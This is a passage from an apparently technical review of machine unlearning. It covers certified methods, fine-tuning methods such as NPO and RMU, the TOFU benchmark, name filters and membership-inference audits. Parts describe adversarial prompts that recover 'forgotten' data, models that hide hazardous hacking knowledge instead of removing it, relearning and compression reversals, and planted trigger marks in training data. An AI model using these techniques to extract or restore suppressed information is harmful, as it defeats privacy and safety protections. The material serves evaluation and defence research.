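Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use saved checkpoints, as replay does. But Rewind-to-Delete returns to a checkpoint that the deleted example has already influenced, trains on the retain set for K steps, and adds noise to cover the remaining difference. For ε up to 1, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of

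σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

where m is the number of deleted examples out of n, G is the largest possible gradient, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and h(K) falls to zero as K approaches the full length of training.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a network with 136,386 weights that predicts the length of hospital stays. With their estimates of G and L, about 3,600 training steps, 1% of the data deleted, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 480 when the provider rewinds half of the training, and about 250 when it rewinds 90%. Noise on that scale would destroy the network. The main comparisons used a standard deviation of 0.01. They acknowledge that all the certified methods they tested were reasonably accurate only at very high values of ε, where ε is a relative scale with no specific theoretical meaning.

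Their proof also requires conditions that most deployed networks don't meet. Each step must use the whole dataset and the step size must be constant, which excludes Adam, a standard training algorithm. The loss must be smooth, so Mu and Klabjan replaced the network's usual activation functions and removed batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training. In practice, they used large batches instead of the whole dataset and estimated G and L from samples, although the proof requires true upper limits.

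Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumptions about the loss or the original training. Their method first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to within a fixed distance of zero, which limits how far apart the original and retrained models can be. It then takes a few dozen steps on the retain set, capping the size of each gradient and adding noise after each step. The deleted data can affect the result only through the starting point, and each noisy step hides more of that effect. The noise severely reduces the model's accuracy, but ordinary training on the retain set can then restore it without weakening the guarantee.

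The table compares both methods with retraining. For the hospital and face networks, the score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Koloskova and colleagues deleted 10% of the data at δ = 10⁻⁵ and counted the epochs (passes through the data) needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Test | Weights | ε | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining | Cost of unlearning | Cost of retraining |
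|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues, small photos in 10 classes | 20,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 23 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Koloskova and colleagues, small photos in 100 classes | top layers only | 1 | 60% | 60% | 32 epochs | 34 epochs |
| Mu and Klabjan, hospital stays | 136,386 | very high | 0.733 | 0.732 | 114 seconds | 231 seconds |
| Mu and Klabjan, faces | 11.2 million | very high | 0.962 | 0.984 | 2.1 hours | 4.6 hours |

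At ε = 1, the savings are small and the fully unlearned network is tiny. Savings were larger at lower accuracy. Reaching 40% on the 10-class photos took 10 epochs instead of 18. In the 100-class test, the lower layers came from a public model and stayed frozen, so the guarantee again covers only the data used to train the upper layers. An audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues found no evidence against either method's stated guarantees.

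### Why speed and accuracy conflict

Larger networks do worse. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the noisy steps of Koloskova and colleagues to ViT-Tiny, a small image model. Its accuracy on the 10-class photos fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it. One reason is that each step adds noise to every weight, so the total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights.

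Dolgova and Stich also argue that the guarantee limits how much time the method can save, because it holds for any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose the method turned a trained model into a good unlearned model in a tenth of the time that retraining takes. The same steps would then have to produce a good model almost as reliably from random weights. The provider could therefore train from scratch ten times faster, and the method would save almost no time compared with the fastest possible retraining.

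If this is right, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report probably come partly from a retraining procedure that was slower than necessary. However, at ε = 1, the argument still allows the chance of a bad result to be up to about 2.7 times higher when starting from random weights. It also applies only to methods that set the number of steps independently of the starting model.

Dolgova and Stich therefore use a measurement instead of assuming the worst case. They trained ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on data altered to imitate a deletion, and used a cautious estimate of the distance between paired models. They also add noise to only one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of the ten classes of photos, unlearning took 0.85 minutes instead of 46, and test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining.

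This certificate is valid only if the distance for the actual request is no larger than the estimate. With ten pairs, there is roughly a one in eleven chance that another pair would exceed the largest distance measured, far above the δ of 10⁻⁵ stated for the experiments. If the estimate later proves too low, the provider can recalculate ε for the same model without repeating the unlearning. Measuring ten pairs also takes twenty training runs, so the approach saves computation only if one calibration is used for many requests. The provider has to calibrate again when the kind of deletion changes substantially.

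All the certified results in this section are for models far smaller than a modern language model. The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion weights, about 3,300 times as many as the face network. With the same noise per weight, the total noise in a network of that size would be nearly 60 times as large.

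## Weight updates and filters without a guarantee

A provider that can neither retrain a large language model nor certify an update to it can still fine-tune the model until it stops giving the deleted information. Fine-tuning takes little computation and works on models that were not prepared for deletion, but there is no proof of how much of the data's influence remains. An output filter takes even less computation.

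In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort twelve fine-tuning methods into three families: those that push the model's predictions away from the forget set, those that disrupt its internal representation of that material, and those that train the model to refuse.

### Raising the loss

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on each example. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, in the hope of undoing what the model learned there. If p(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer y after the prompt x, gradient ascent minimises

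L = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set

The logarithm has no lower limit, so this procedure never finishes. Suppose the one-number model holds 60 and the provider wants to remove the 114. At each step, gradient ascent moves the number away from 114 by a tenth of the distance between them. After three steps the number is 42.1, close to the 42 that retraining would give. But the objective doesn't include 42 as a target, so the number keeps falling and reaches −26 after ten steps.

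In a language model, the same weights produce every other answer, so the damage spreads to those answers too. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent briefly brought a model closer to the retrained reference, then quickly made it useless for everything. Adding a term that rewards performance on the retain set helps, but not always enough. When Zhang and colleagues asked one such model for the name of an author it was supposed to forget, it answered "narr narr narr narr".

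Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, and β is a positive number that controls how soon the updates fade. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

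For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the unwanted answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). It starts at w = 2, where the probability is 88%. With a step size of 1 and β = 1, gradient ascent and NPO both lower w by 0.12 in the first step. By w = −5 the probability is only 0.7%, but gradient ascent's step has grown to 0.99, while NPO's has shrunk to 0.015.

NPO is adapted from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but NPO uses only the rejected ones. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimNPO, a simpler version that doesn't compare the model being updated with the original.

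NPO only trains the model to avoid certain answers. When asked for the same author's name, a model that Zhang and colleagues had treated with NPO gave the wrong name in a fluent sentence. That does no harm when the author is fictional. With a real person, the provider might replace a true statement with a false one, and CNIL counts false statements as a harm in their own right.

### Choosing the new answer or the weights

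A provider can avoid invented answers by choosing what the model says instead. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on the questions in the forget set with "I don't know" as the answer, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. AltPO, a variant, penalises the original answer and rewards a plausible alternative. Another method, RMU, redirects the model's internal signals whenever the model processes text from the forget set.

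Other methods restrict which weights may change. Shrishak describes saliency unlearning for image models. It estimates which weights are most relevant to the forget set, then trains the model on random labels for those examples. This should spare the rest of the model if the unwanted information is concentrated in a few weights. That seems to be true of some memorised passages, but probably not of everything a model learns from a document.

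*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report, describes a method from Hefei University of Technology that combines both ideas. The researchers fine-tune a model to refuse questions about certain people, and separately fine-tune it on a little of the knowledge it should keep. They compare the two sets of weight changes and drop the refusal updates that are relatively large and conflict with the retained knowledge. In tests on 1,000 invented people with generated portraits, the model refused fluently and could still interpret medical images of eyes. An older method had left a model repeating one word, even when asked about the hair colour in a photograph, but that model would still have scored well on a test that only counted leaked details.

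### TOFU and forget quality

Researchers often compare these methods on *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. These authors don't exist, so a language model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retrained reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little compute because the dataset has just 4,000 questions.

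For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a "truth ratio":

R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the correct answer, reworded

Both probabilities are adjusted for length. If the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might be that the author writes romance. A model that has learned the fact gives the correct answer a higher probability, so its ratio is low.

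The benchmark then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test measures the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget-quality score. A model fine-tuned on all 200 authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ in one comparison, so the test easily detects when nothing has been unlearned.

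Maini and colleagues tried four basic methods, including gradient ascent and training the model to answer "I don't know". None reached a forget-quality score of 0.05 when forgetting two fictitious authors. With larger forget sets, some models scored well but had become unusable. Zhang and colleagues later reported reasonable results with negative preference optimization (NPO), even when forgetting half of the fictitious authors.

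A high score means that the test found no clear difference from the reference, which is weaker than evidence that no difference exists. Two authors give only 40 questions, so the two distributions can be 30 percentage points apart at their widest and still give a p-value just above 0.05. A difference of about two questions separates a score of 0.919 from one of 0.999.

The score also depends on which answers the benchmark checks. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to make a Llama model with 8 billion weights forget two authors. The score rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, yet the model still reproduced original answers word for word. An improved score can therefore be misleading, but this example doesn't show that a passing score can be, since 10⁻⁵ is still a clear failure.

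They also sampled 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned model and the reference, and measured how likely each model was to give the other's answers. More worryingly, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference by this measure than it had been before unlearning. This can happen because a model that has never heard of an author usually makes up a fluent answer, whereas an unlearned model may refuse or produce nonsense.

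A provider can get a high score without changing the weights. *Nullify* (2026) adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs and needs no training. It scored 0.96 when made to forget ten authors and 0.58 when made to forget twenty.

Other measures have similar weaknesses. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) applied seven of them to text closely related to the forget set. In 61% of the comparisons, the average result differed from the result on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. A provider could therefore pass when tested on the exact documents in a request and fail when tested on others about the same subject.

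### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models with high forget-quality scores still reveal the answers when someone tries to extract them. Microsoft Research presented the work on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion weights) on all the TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model itself, and the other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt.

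| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

The recovery rate is the share of adversarial prompts that led the model to reveal at least part of an answer, as scored by an automatic judge. Unlearning lowered it by only 3 to 15 percentage points. SimNPO had an almost perfect forget-quality score, but three quarters of the adversarial prompts against it still succeeded.

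These rates would be easier to interpret if Gupta and colleagues had also tested the reference model, which was not trained on the two authors. Its rate would presumably be above zero, because some answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a successful recovery is that one author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from his name.

The judge also makes mistakes. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted an invented answer, such as the wrong professions for an author's parents, as a leak. In the third, it had missed a real leak.

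Guessing can't explain all of the results, though, because some of the supposedly unlearned models reproduced whole sentences from the original answers, including the name of a literary prize. The study is good evidence that these methods leave recoverable information behind, but it doesn't establish how much of the 73% to 84% is real recovery. It also covers only one small model and 40 questions.

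The methods leaked on different questions. The correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29, so an auditor can't assume the questions that exposed one model will expose another.

### Compression

Deleted information can also return after a routine change to the model. Providers often compress a finished model to run on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values (16 with 4-bit compression). Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, and if the old and new values round to the same number, compression cancels the change. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that when this happens to enough weights, the compressed unlearned model becomes indistinguishable from the compressed original.

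*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning moves each weight of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 10⁻⁶, while the rounding step is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. At those sizes, only about one weight in 840 would round to a different value. In its tests, some of the forgotten knowledge came back with every gradient-based method, though the measured increases were a modest 0.06 to 0.07.

The method puts the whole update into the few weights that matter most. Confining an update of the same total size to a thousandth of the weights moves each of them about 32 times as far. Even these larger changes would be much smaller than the rounding step here, so the method also sets a minimum size for each change.

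More recent methods hold up better under quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026) reported a substantial improvement from changing about 0.1% of the weights. *KUDA* (2026) found that compressing the model to 4 or 8 bits did not consistently restore the unlearned material, though 4-bit compression somewhat reduced the model's general performance.

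*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) claims that its method keeps memorisation low after 4-bit compression. Its results on books support this, but on news articles compression raised the score for verbatim recall from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of the content from 19.4 to 28.8.

### Further training

Further training seems to be a bigger problem for unlearning than compression. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a collection of small models. Compression rarely brought the forgotten answers back, but when trained on the forget set again, many unlearned models learned it faster than the reference model did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

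A likely reason, according to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, is that unlearning cuts the connection between a question and its answer but leaves the underlying structure in place. New training then only has to restore that connection, which is much easier than learning the material from scratch.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that such tests often add information to the model. A model retrained on the deleted facts may repeat them only because it has learned them again. This criticism is fair for many tests, but testers can avoid the problem, for example by retraining on some of the deleted facts and asking about others that can't be worked out from them. Researchers who did this in 2024 restored 88% of the original accuracy, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

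That article, from a Chinese technology outlet, mainly covers research Anthropic published in November 2026 on models trained to forget hacking knowledge. Some of these models scored close to chance on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seemed to compute the answer partway through its processing and suppress it near the end.

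Hacking knowledge comes from many documents, so the results may not apply to one person's record. But they suggest that some unlearning methods act much like a filter inside the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that no standard evaluation yet reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

A fact can also survive because the model retains related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could often infer a seemingly erased fact from related facts, even when they assigned those facts low confidence. A model that no longer links Anna Berg with alcoholism might still link her with the clinic she attended, and the clinic with treating alcoholism.

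### Output filters and blocked names

The simplest output filters block an answer if it contains a name or phrase on a list. Others use a trained classifier to recognise unwanted content and can also catch paraphrases.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed that block.

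For someone in Hood's position, a block like this works immediately, is easy for them to check, and stops ChatGPT from repeating the false claim in any sentence that contains the name. It also doesn't make the model worse at anything else.

But a name filter also blocks true statements, and it affects everyone with the same name. While the block was in place, a job applicant called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to edit a CV with his name at the top. The person who wanted the block loses the same uses. A list of names can grow to any length with little extra computation, but each new entry affects more people who never asked for the block.

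Classifiers avoid some of this but make other errors, and when the protected information is rare, most of the answers they block may be harmless. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains someone's protected details, and a filter correctly judges 99% of the answers with such details and 99% of those without. Out of 10 million answers, it would block 99 of the 100 that contain protected details, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. The provider can make the filter less sensitive, but then it will miss more answers with protected details.

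Name filters also miss answers that identify a person without the exact name, for example by nickname or job title. A user who asks about "the mayor who went to prison for bribery" may get the false story with no name in it.

A filter does not change the model, so the same answer would return if the provider switched the filter off. The filter also protects only the product that has it. In 2024, developers using OpenAI's models through its API reported that the blocked names appeared normally.

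Instructions in the prompt have the same limitation. Maini and colleagues say that this approach gives no real privacy in the sense of the right to be forgotten, and Dorna and colleagues consider it impractical as requests accumulate. The results for SPUL and ICUL are consistent with that view, since both had almost no forget quality left with twenty authors to forget. *Nullify* did much better, so the problem may be specific to those two methods and not shared by every method that leaves the weights unchanged.

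### When retraining is out of reach

The best argument for approximate unlearning is that people may otherwise get only a filter for as long as a large model is in service, if the provider can't afford to retrain it and didn't design it for deletion. Maini and colleagues ran all their unlearning experiments on two graphics processors and let the computation grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Even with a much larger model, a provider could expect to finish such an update within the GDPR's one-month deadline.

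Unlike a filter, a weight update stays with the model. If a provider licenses its weights to a hospital or publishes them online, every new copy includes the update, but whoever runs the copy can leave out the filter. An update can also be narrower than a name filter. The model can learn not to reveal Anna Berg's treatment and still help her write a letter.

An update that stops the model from outputting someone's home address protects that person from ordinary users, as a working filter does, even if an expert could still recover the address. This argument is much weaker for information that someone has a strong motive to extract, such as the new address of a person hiding from a violent partner.

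Benchmarks may also make the task look harder than it is for a typical request. The models in TOFU train on 20 questions about each author five times, at the end of training. Maini and colleagues expect most real requests to come from people who appear only a few times in the training data, and are optimistic that a model can forget such people without much damage. But a real provider has to find the relevant documents itself, while TOFU supplies the exact forget set.

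These methods don't help someone who objects to the training itself. If someone mainly wants the model to stop disclosing something, the provider could combine a weight update with a filter and retest both after every compression or fine-tuning run. If the provider also leaves the record out of the next model's training data, the update only has to last until that model replaces the current one.

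## Testing a model for traces of a deleted example

After a provider updates a model's weights to remove a person's record, both the provider and the person who asked for deletion need evidence that the record no longer affects the model. Benchmark scores such as forget quality measure how a method performs on invented authors, so they can't provide that evidence for a real record. The usual tool is membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied the basic version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, in which someone who can only query a model tries to find out whether a record was in its training data. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that a person was in hospital.

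### How a membership test works

Suppose a provider claims to have unlearned one photograph from an image classifier. An auditor who has the provider's code and similar data can train many comparison models, half with the photograph and half without. The auditor runs the provider's unlearning procedure on the models trained with the photograph, then tests every comparison model on it and records the loss, or equivalently the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The auditor then measures the audited model's loss on the photograph and checks which group's losses it resembles more.

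The auditor can convert each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose the models that never saw the photograph average 0 on this scale (a probability of 50%), the models that unlearned it average 2 (88%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The audited model gives the correct label a probability of 82%, which is 1.5 on the scale. At 1.5, the curve centred on 2 is about 2.7 times as high as the curve centred on 0. An auditor who started with even odds would now put the chance that the model once learned the photograph at 73%.

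Unlearning can also overshoot. If the models that unlearned the photograph average −2, an unusually low probability for the correct label is a sign that a model was once trained on the photograph.

The auditor can leave out the unlearning step and compare models trained on the photograph with models trained without it. This version of the test is suited to catching a provider that did nothing to remove the photograph, while the version with the unlearning step is better at catching a removal procedure that works badly.

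### What one result is worth

Two rates determine how informative a test result is. The true positive rate is the share of examples still in the model that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of properly removed examples that it flags.

Suppose the test flags 5% of retained examples and 1% of removed ones, and an auditor applies it to 2,000 examples, half retained and half removed. The test flags 50 retained examples and 10 removed ones, so a flagged example has a 50 in 60 chance (83%) of still being in the model. Of the 1,940 unflagged examples, 950 (49%) are still in the model.

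A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence against the provider, but the absence of a flag only lowers an auditor's suspicion from 50% to 49%. A provider that tests one person's record and finds nothing has given that person almost no evidence that the record was deleted. The auditor's suspicion after a flag also depends on where it started. An auditor who began at 10% would end at 36%.

The same test gives the right answer for 1,040 of the 2,000 examples, an average accuracy of 52%. A provider could quote this near-chance figure as proof of privacy even if the test reliably exposes a few people. The 50 retained examples that the test flags may be the same ones every time, such as the unusual records that models memorise most. The test might then work almost perfectly for those people and fail for everyone else, yet its average accuracy could be the same as if everyone shared a faint risk.

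The two rates also put a lower limit on ε. With δ = 0, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. If the provider ran its unlearning procedure on the examples with the 5% rate, and retrained without those with the 1% rate, a flag is five times as likely after unlearning. So ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use the general formula, which takes the larger of

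ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of cases that the test misses, here 95%. With δ = 0 the two values are 0.04 and 1.6. A better test might raise the limit, but a worse test can't lower the true ε. A δ of 0.04 would account for the whole difference even with ε = 0, but such a procedure could fail completely for four people in a hundred.

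An auditor who tests many records learns much more about the provider than about any individual. Suppose 1,000 people have asked for deletion. The auditor should expect about 50 flags if the provider ignored every request, and about 10 if it honored them all. Chance will rarely hide that difference if the results are roughly independent. But a provider that ignored only 100 of the requests would produce about 14 flags, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

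*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who runs several independent tests and declares a violation if the model fails any of them. At the rates above, 20 such tests would have a 64% chance of catching a provider that had removed nothing and an 18% chance of accusing an honest provider. This rule therefore needs a test with a much lower false positive rate.

### A separate test for each example

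Early evaluations of unlearning mostly used one rule for all examples, such as flagging everything with a loss below a fixed threshold. This works badly because loss also depends on how typical an example is. A typical photograph of a horse has a low loss even in a model that wasn't trained on it, while a strange one may have a high loss even after training. The comparison described above avoids this problem by measuring each example only against other models' results on that same example.

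Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then applied each unlearning method to every classifier with 40 different random sets of 200 photographs, all from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as comparison models and audited the other half. For each photograph, they had 128 comparison models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

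Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the single-rule test's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests that little trace was left. But the per-example test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Every unlearning method also left some photographs easier to identify than before. The two tests ranked the methods in much the same order, so the single-rule test, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods.

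Hayes and colleagues also tested a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, plus 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information (such as a Jane Doe's salary) and 100 false answers to simple questions. The model memorised all 300 additions, and the team tried to make it forget one group at a time. For the personal information and the false answers, the accuracy of the per-example test never fell below 80%. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but more passes made them detectable again because their losses became abnormally high.

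This suggests that each example needs its own stopping point. Hayes and colleagues tried this by dropping each random string from unlearning once its loss reached the average for models that had never seen it. The test was still right more than 75% of the time. Unlearning the remaining strings kept raising the loss on the ones they had dropped, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string.

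Chance also affects individual results. The team took one photograph that the test usually identified easily and unlearned it from 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data. The test missed it in ten of them. A single audit could therefore miss traces of a deleted example because of how the provider happened to shuffle its data.

In these experiments, the auditor had the training code, the unlearning code and data from the same source, which an outsider seldom has. The test also assumes that results follow a single bell curve, so it can fail when a procedure leaves them in two clusters.

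### The first NeurIPS unlearning competition

A public competition attached to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used the same approach to judge entries between September and November 2023. Entrants received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, and had to remove the influence of some of the people in its training data. Their code could take no more than about a fifth of the time needed for retraining. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised the competition, 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions.

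To score an entry, the organisers produced 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, they tried many rules for telling the two groups apart and used the most successful one to estimate ε. The points for a photograph halved with each step of 0.5 up in its ε. The organisers averaged the points over all deleted photographs, then reduced the score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

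Most of the leading entries had two stages. The first deliberately damaged the model, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and the second repaired it by training on the retain set. In a later and more careful evaluation, several of these entries beat the best methods from earlier research. The entry that achieved the most thorough forgetting removed 99% of the model's weights and lost the most points for accuracy.

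Triantafillou and colleagues point out that entrants tuned their methods to this score, while the earlier methods were designed for other goals. When they applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no adjustment, only some of the top entries still outperformed the earlier methods. They also found that a popular shortcut, comparing the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set, was a poor substitute for the score, because methods with similar accuracy gaps could score very differently.

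The competition also showed that good evidence takes a lot of computation. The most careful evaluation repeated the whole comparison 20 times with 1,024 new models of each kind, which required training 20,480 models on the full data and another 20,480 on the retain set. Reusing models greatly reduced the training needed and did not change the ranking. The version that needed the least computation, which the competition itself had used, started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated one of the leading entries.

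A provider that uses unlearning to avoid retraining a model once can't sensibly retrain it hundreds of times to check the result. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the provider could evaluate a method once and rely on that evaluation for later deletion requests. It would need good evidence that the method works equally well on new forget sets, and the results on handwritten characters are not encouraging.

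### The July 2026 audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that needs fewer training runs because it tests many deletions at once. The auditor sets aside a pool of examples and, in each run, adds a random half of them to the training data. The provider's code trains a model and then unlearns that half. The auditor guesses from the final model's answers which examples were in the training data, and may abstain on doubtful ones. If the unlearning were perfect, the answers would contain no information about which half the auditor had added, so about half of the guesses would be right.

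The auditor uses the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. If each unlearned model can differ from a retrained one by up to ε, two unlearned models can differ from each other by up to 2ε, so the auditor halves this bound. The auditor also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, which makes the audit stricter than most real attacks.

The team audited methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on the lines of 300 Shakespearean roles. For the photograph pool, the team chose 4,500 pictures at random in one version and from categories that hardly appeared in the retain set in the other. The table gives the lower bounds on ε, with ranges where the team tried several settings.

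| Method | Photographs, random | Photographs, separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Koloskova and colleagues (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

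The Newton-style update had the highest bound, and its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. A provider that cites a proof without checking its conditions may therefore have no protection. Using five times as much noise reduced the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. Ten times the original noise reduced the bound to 0.2 and accuracy to 19%.

Even ε = 5 is a very weak guarantee, so a lower bound of 80 rules out any useful guarantee with δ = 0. But ε here covers all 2,250 or so photographs deleted in a run. By the paper's formula, an auditor can reach a bound of 80 by being right in only about 66% of the guesses. Faint traces of many photographs add up to a very large ε, so the bound doesn't show that anyone could identify one deleted photograph with confidence.

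The low bounds for certified methods should be interpreted with similar care. To audit the method of Koloskova and colleagues, the team grouped the photographs into six batches of 750 and guessed which three had been in the training data. There are only 20 possible answers, so even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound on ε of about 3.2. The audit could therefore have contradicted a claim of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 10, and one of the settings that passed had a stated ε of 100,000.

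The team also audited the rewinding method of Mu and Klabjan and again found small bounds. To meet the conditions of the method's proof, they used the whole dataset at every training step, which left the original model only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that unlearning would need to remove.

To find out how much of the result reflects a weak audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested two much simpler models whose weights the auditor could examine directly. The audit gave a bound of about 2.5 for a stated ε of 10 in one model, and about 1.5 for a stated ε of 50 in the other. These results alone don't show whether the stated values are too cautious or the audit misses most of the leakage.

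Each audit of an uncertified method took 60 rounds of training and unlearning. The models were small enough for a round to finish within an hour on one graphics processor. Sixty training runs of the 7-billion-weight FlexOlmo model would take about 2.2 million processor-hours. The main analysis also covers only δ = 0, although the certified methods it examines all allow a small δ.

### Marks planted before training

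A person without comparison models can still get strong evidence by marking their data before handing it over. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a scheme, later published as Athena, in which users hide a private mark in their data. For photographs, a user picks four pixels at random, sets them to a fixed value in some of the pictures, and gives those pictures a wrong label, such as "frog". A model trained on them learns to output "frog" for any picture that contains the mark.

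After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new pictures with the same mark. On one dataset of small photographs, the model gave the planted label 95.7% of the time if the user's data were still in the training set, compared with 7.8% by accident if the data had never been there.

The user then needs a threshold for accusing the provider of keeping the data. With 30 test pictures, a provider that deleted the data should return the planted label about twice, and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it nine or more times, so the user sets the threshold at nine. A provider that kept the data would return the label about 29 times, and its chance of staying below nine is about 4 in 10²⁴. Even with only five pictures and a threshold of four, the user would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once in 6,000 cases and miss a dishonest one in about 2% of cases.

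A negative result is meaningful in this test, unlike in an ordinary membership test. If the model reliably gave the planted label before the deletion request and almost never gives it afterwards, the marked pictures have probably stopped affecting it. The user should therefore test the mark before requesting deletion and again soon after, because later training can erase a mark without any deletion.

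In the main experiments, 5% of users took part and marked half of their examples. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The scheme also worked on news articles, where users replaced four of the last 15 words. However, a user needs at least a few tens of examples and must be able to edit them and choose their labels.

Individual results again differed from the averages. A few users whose data were not in the training set still saw their planted label often, probably because someone else had chosen a similar mark and the same label. These users would have wrongly accused the provider. Sommer and colleagues recommend that users pool their results or plant several marks each. When the provider kept the data, a single user on the dataset above had a 3.8% chance of not reaching the intended confidence, while three users together had less than a one in 100,000 chance.

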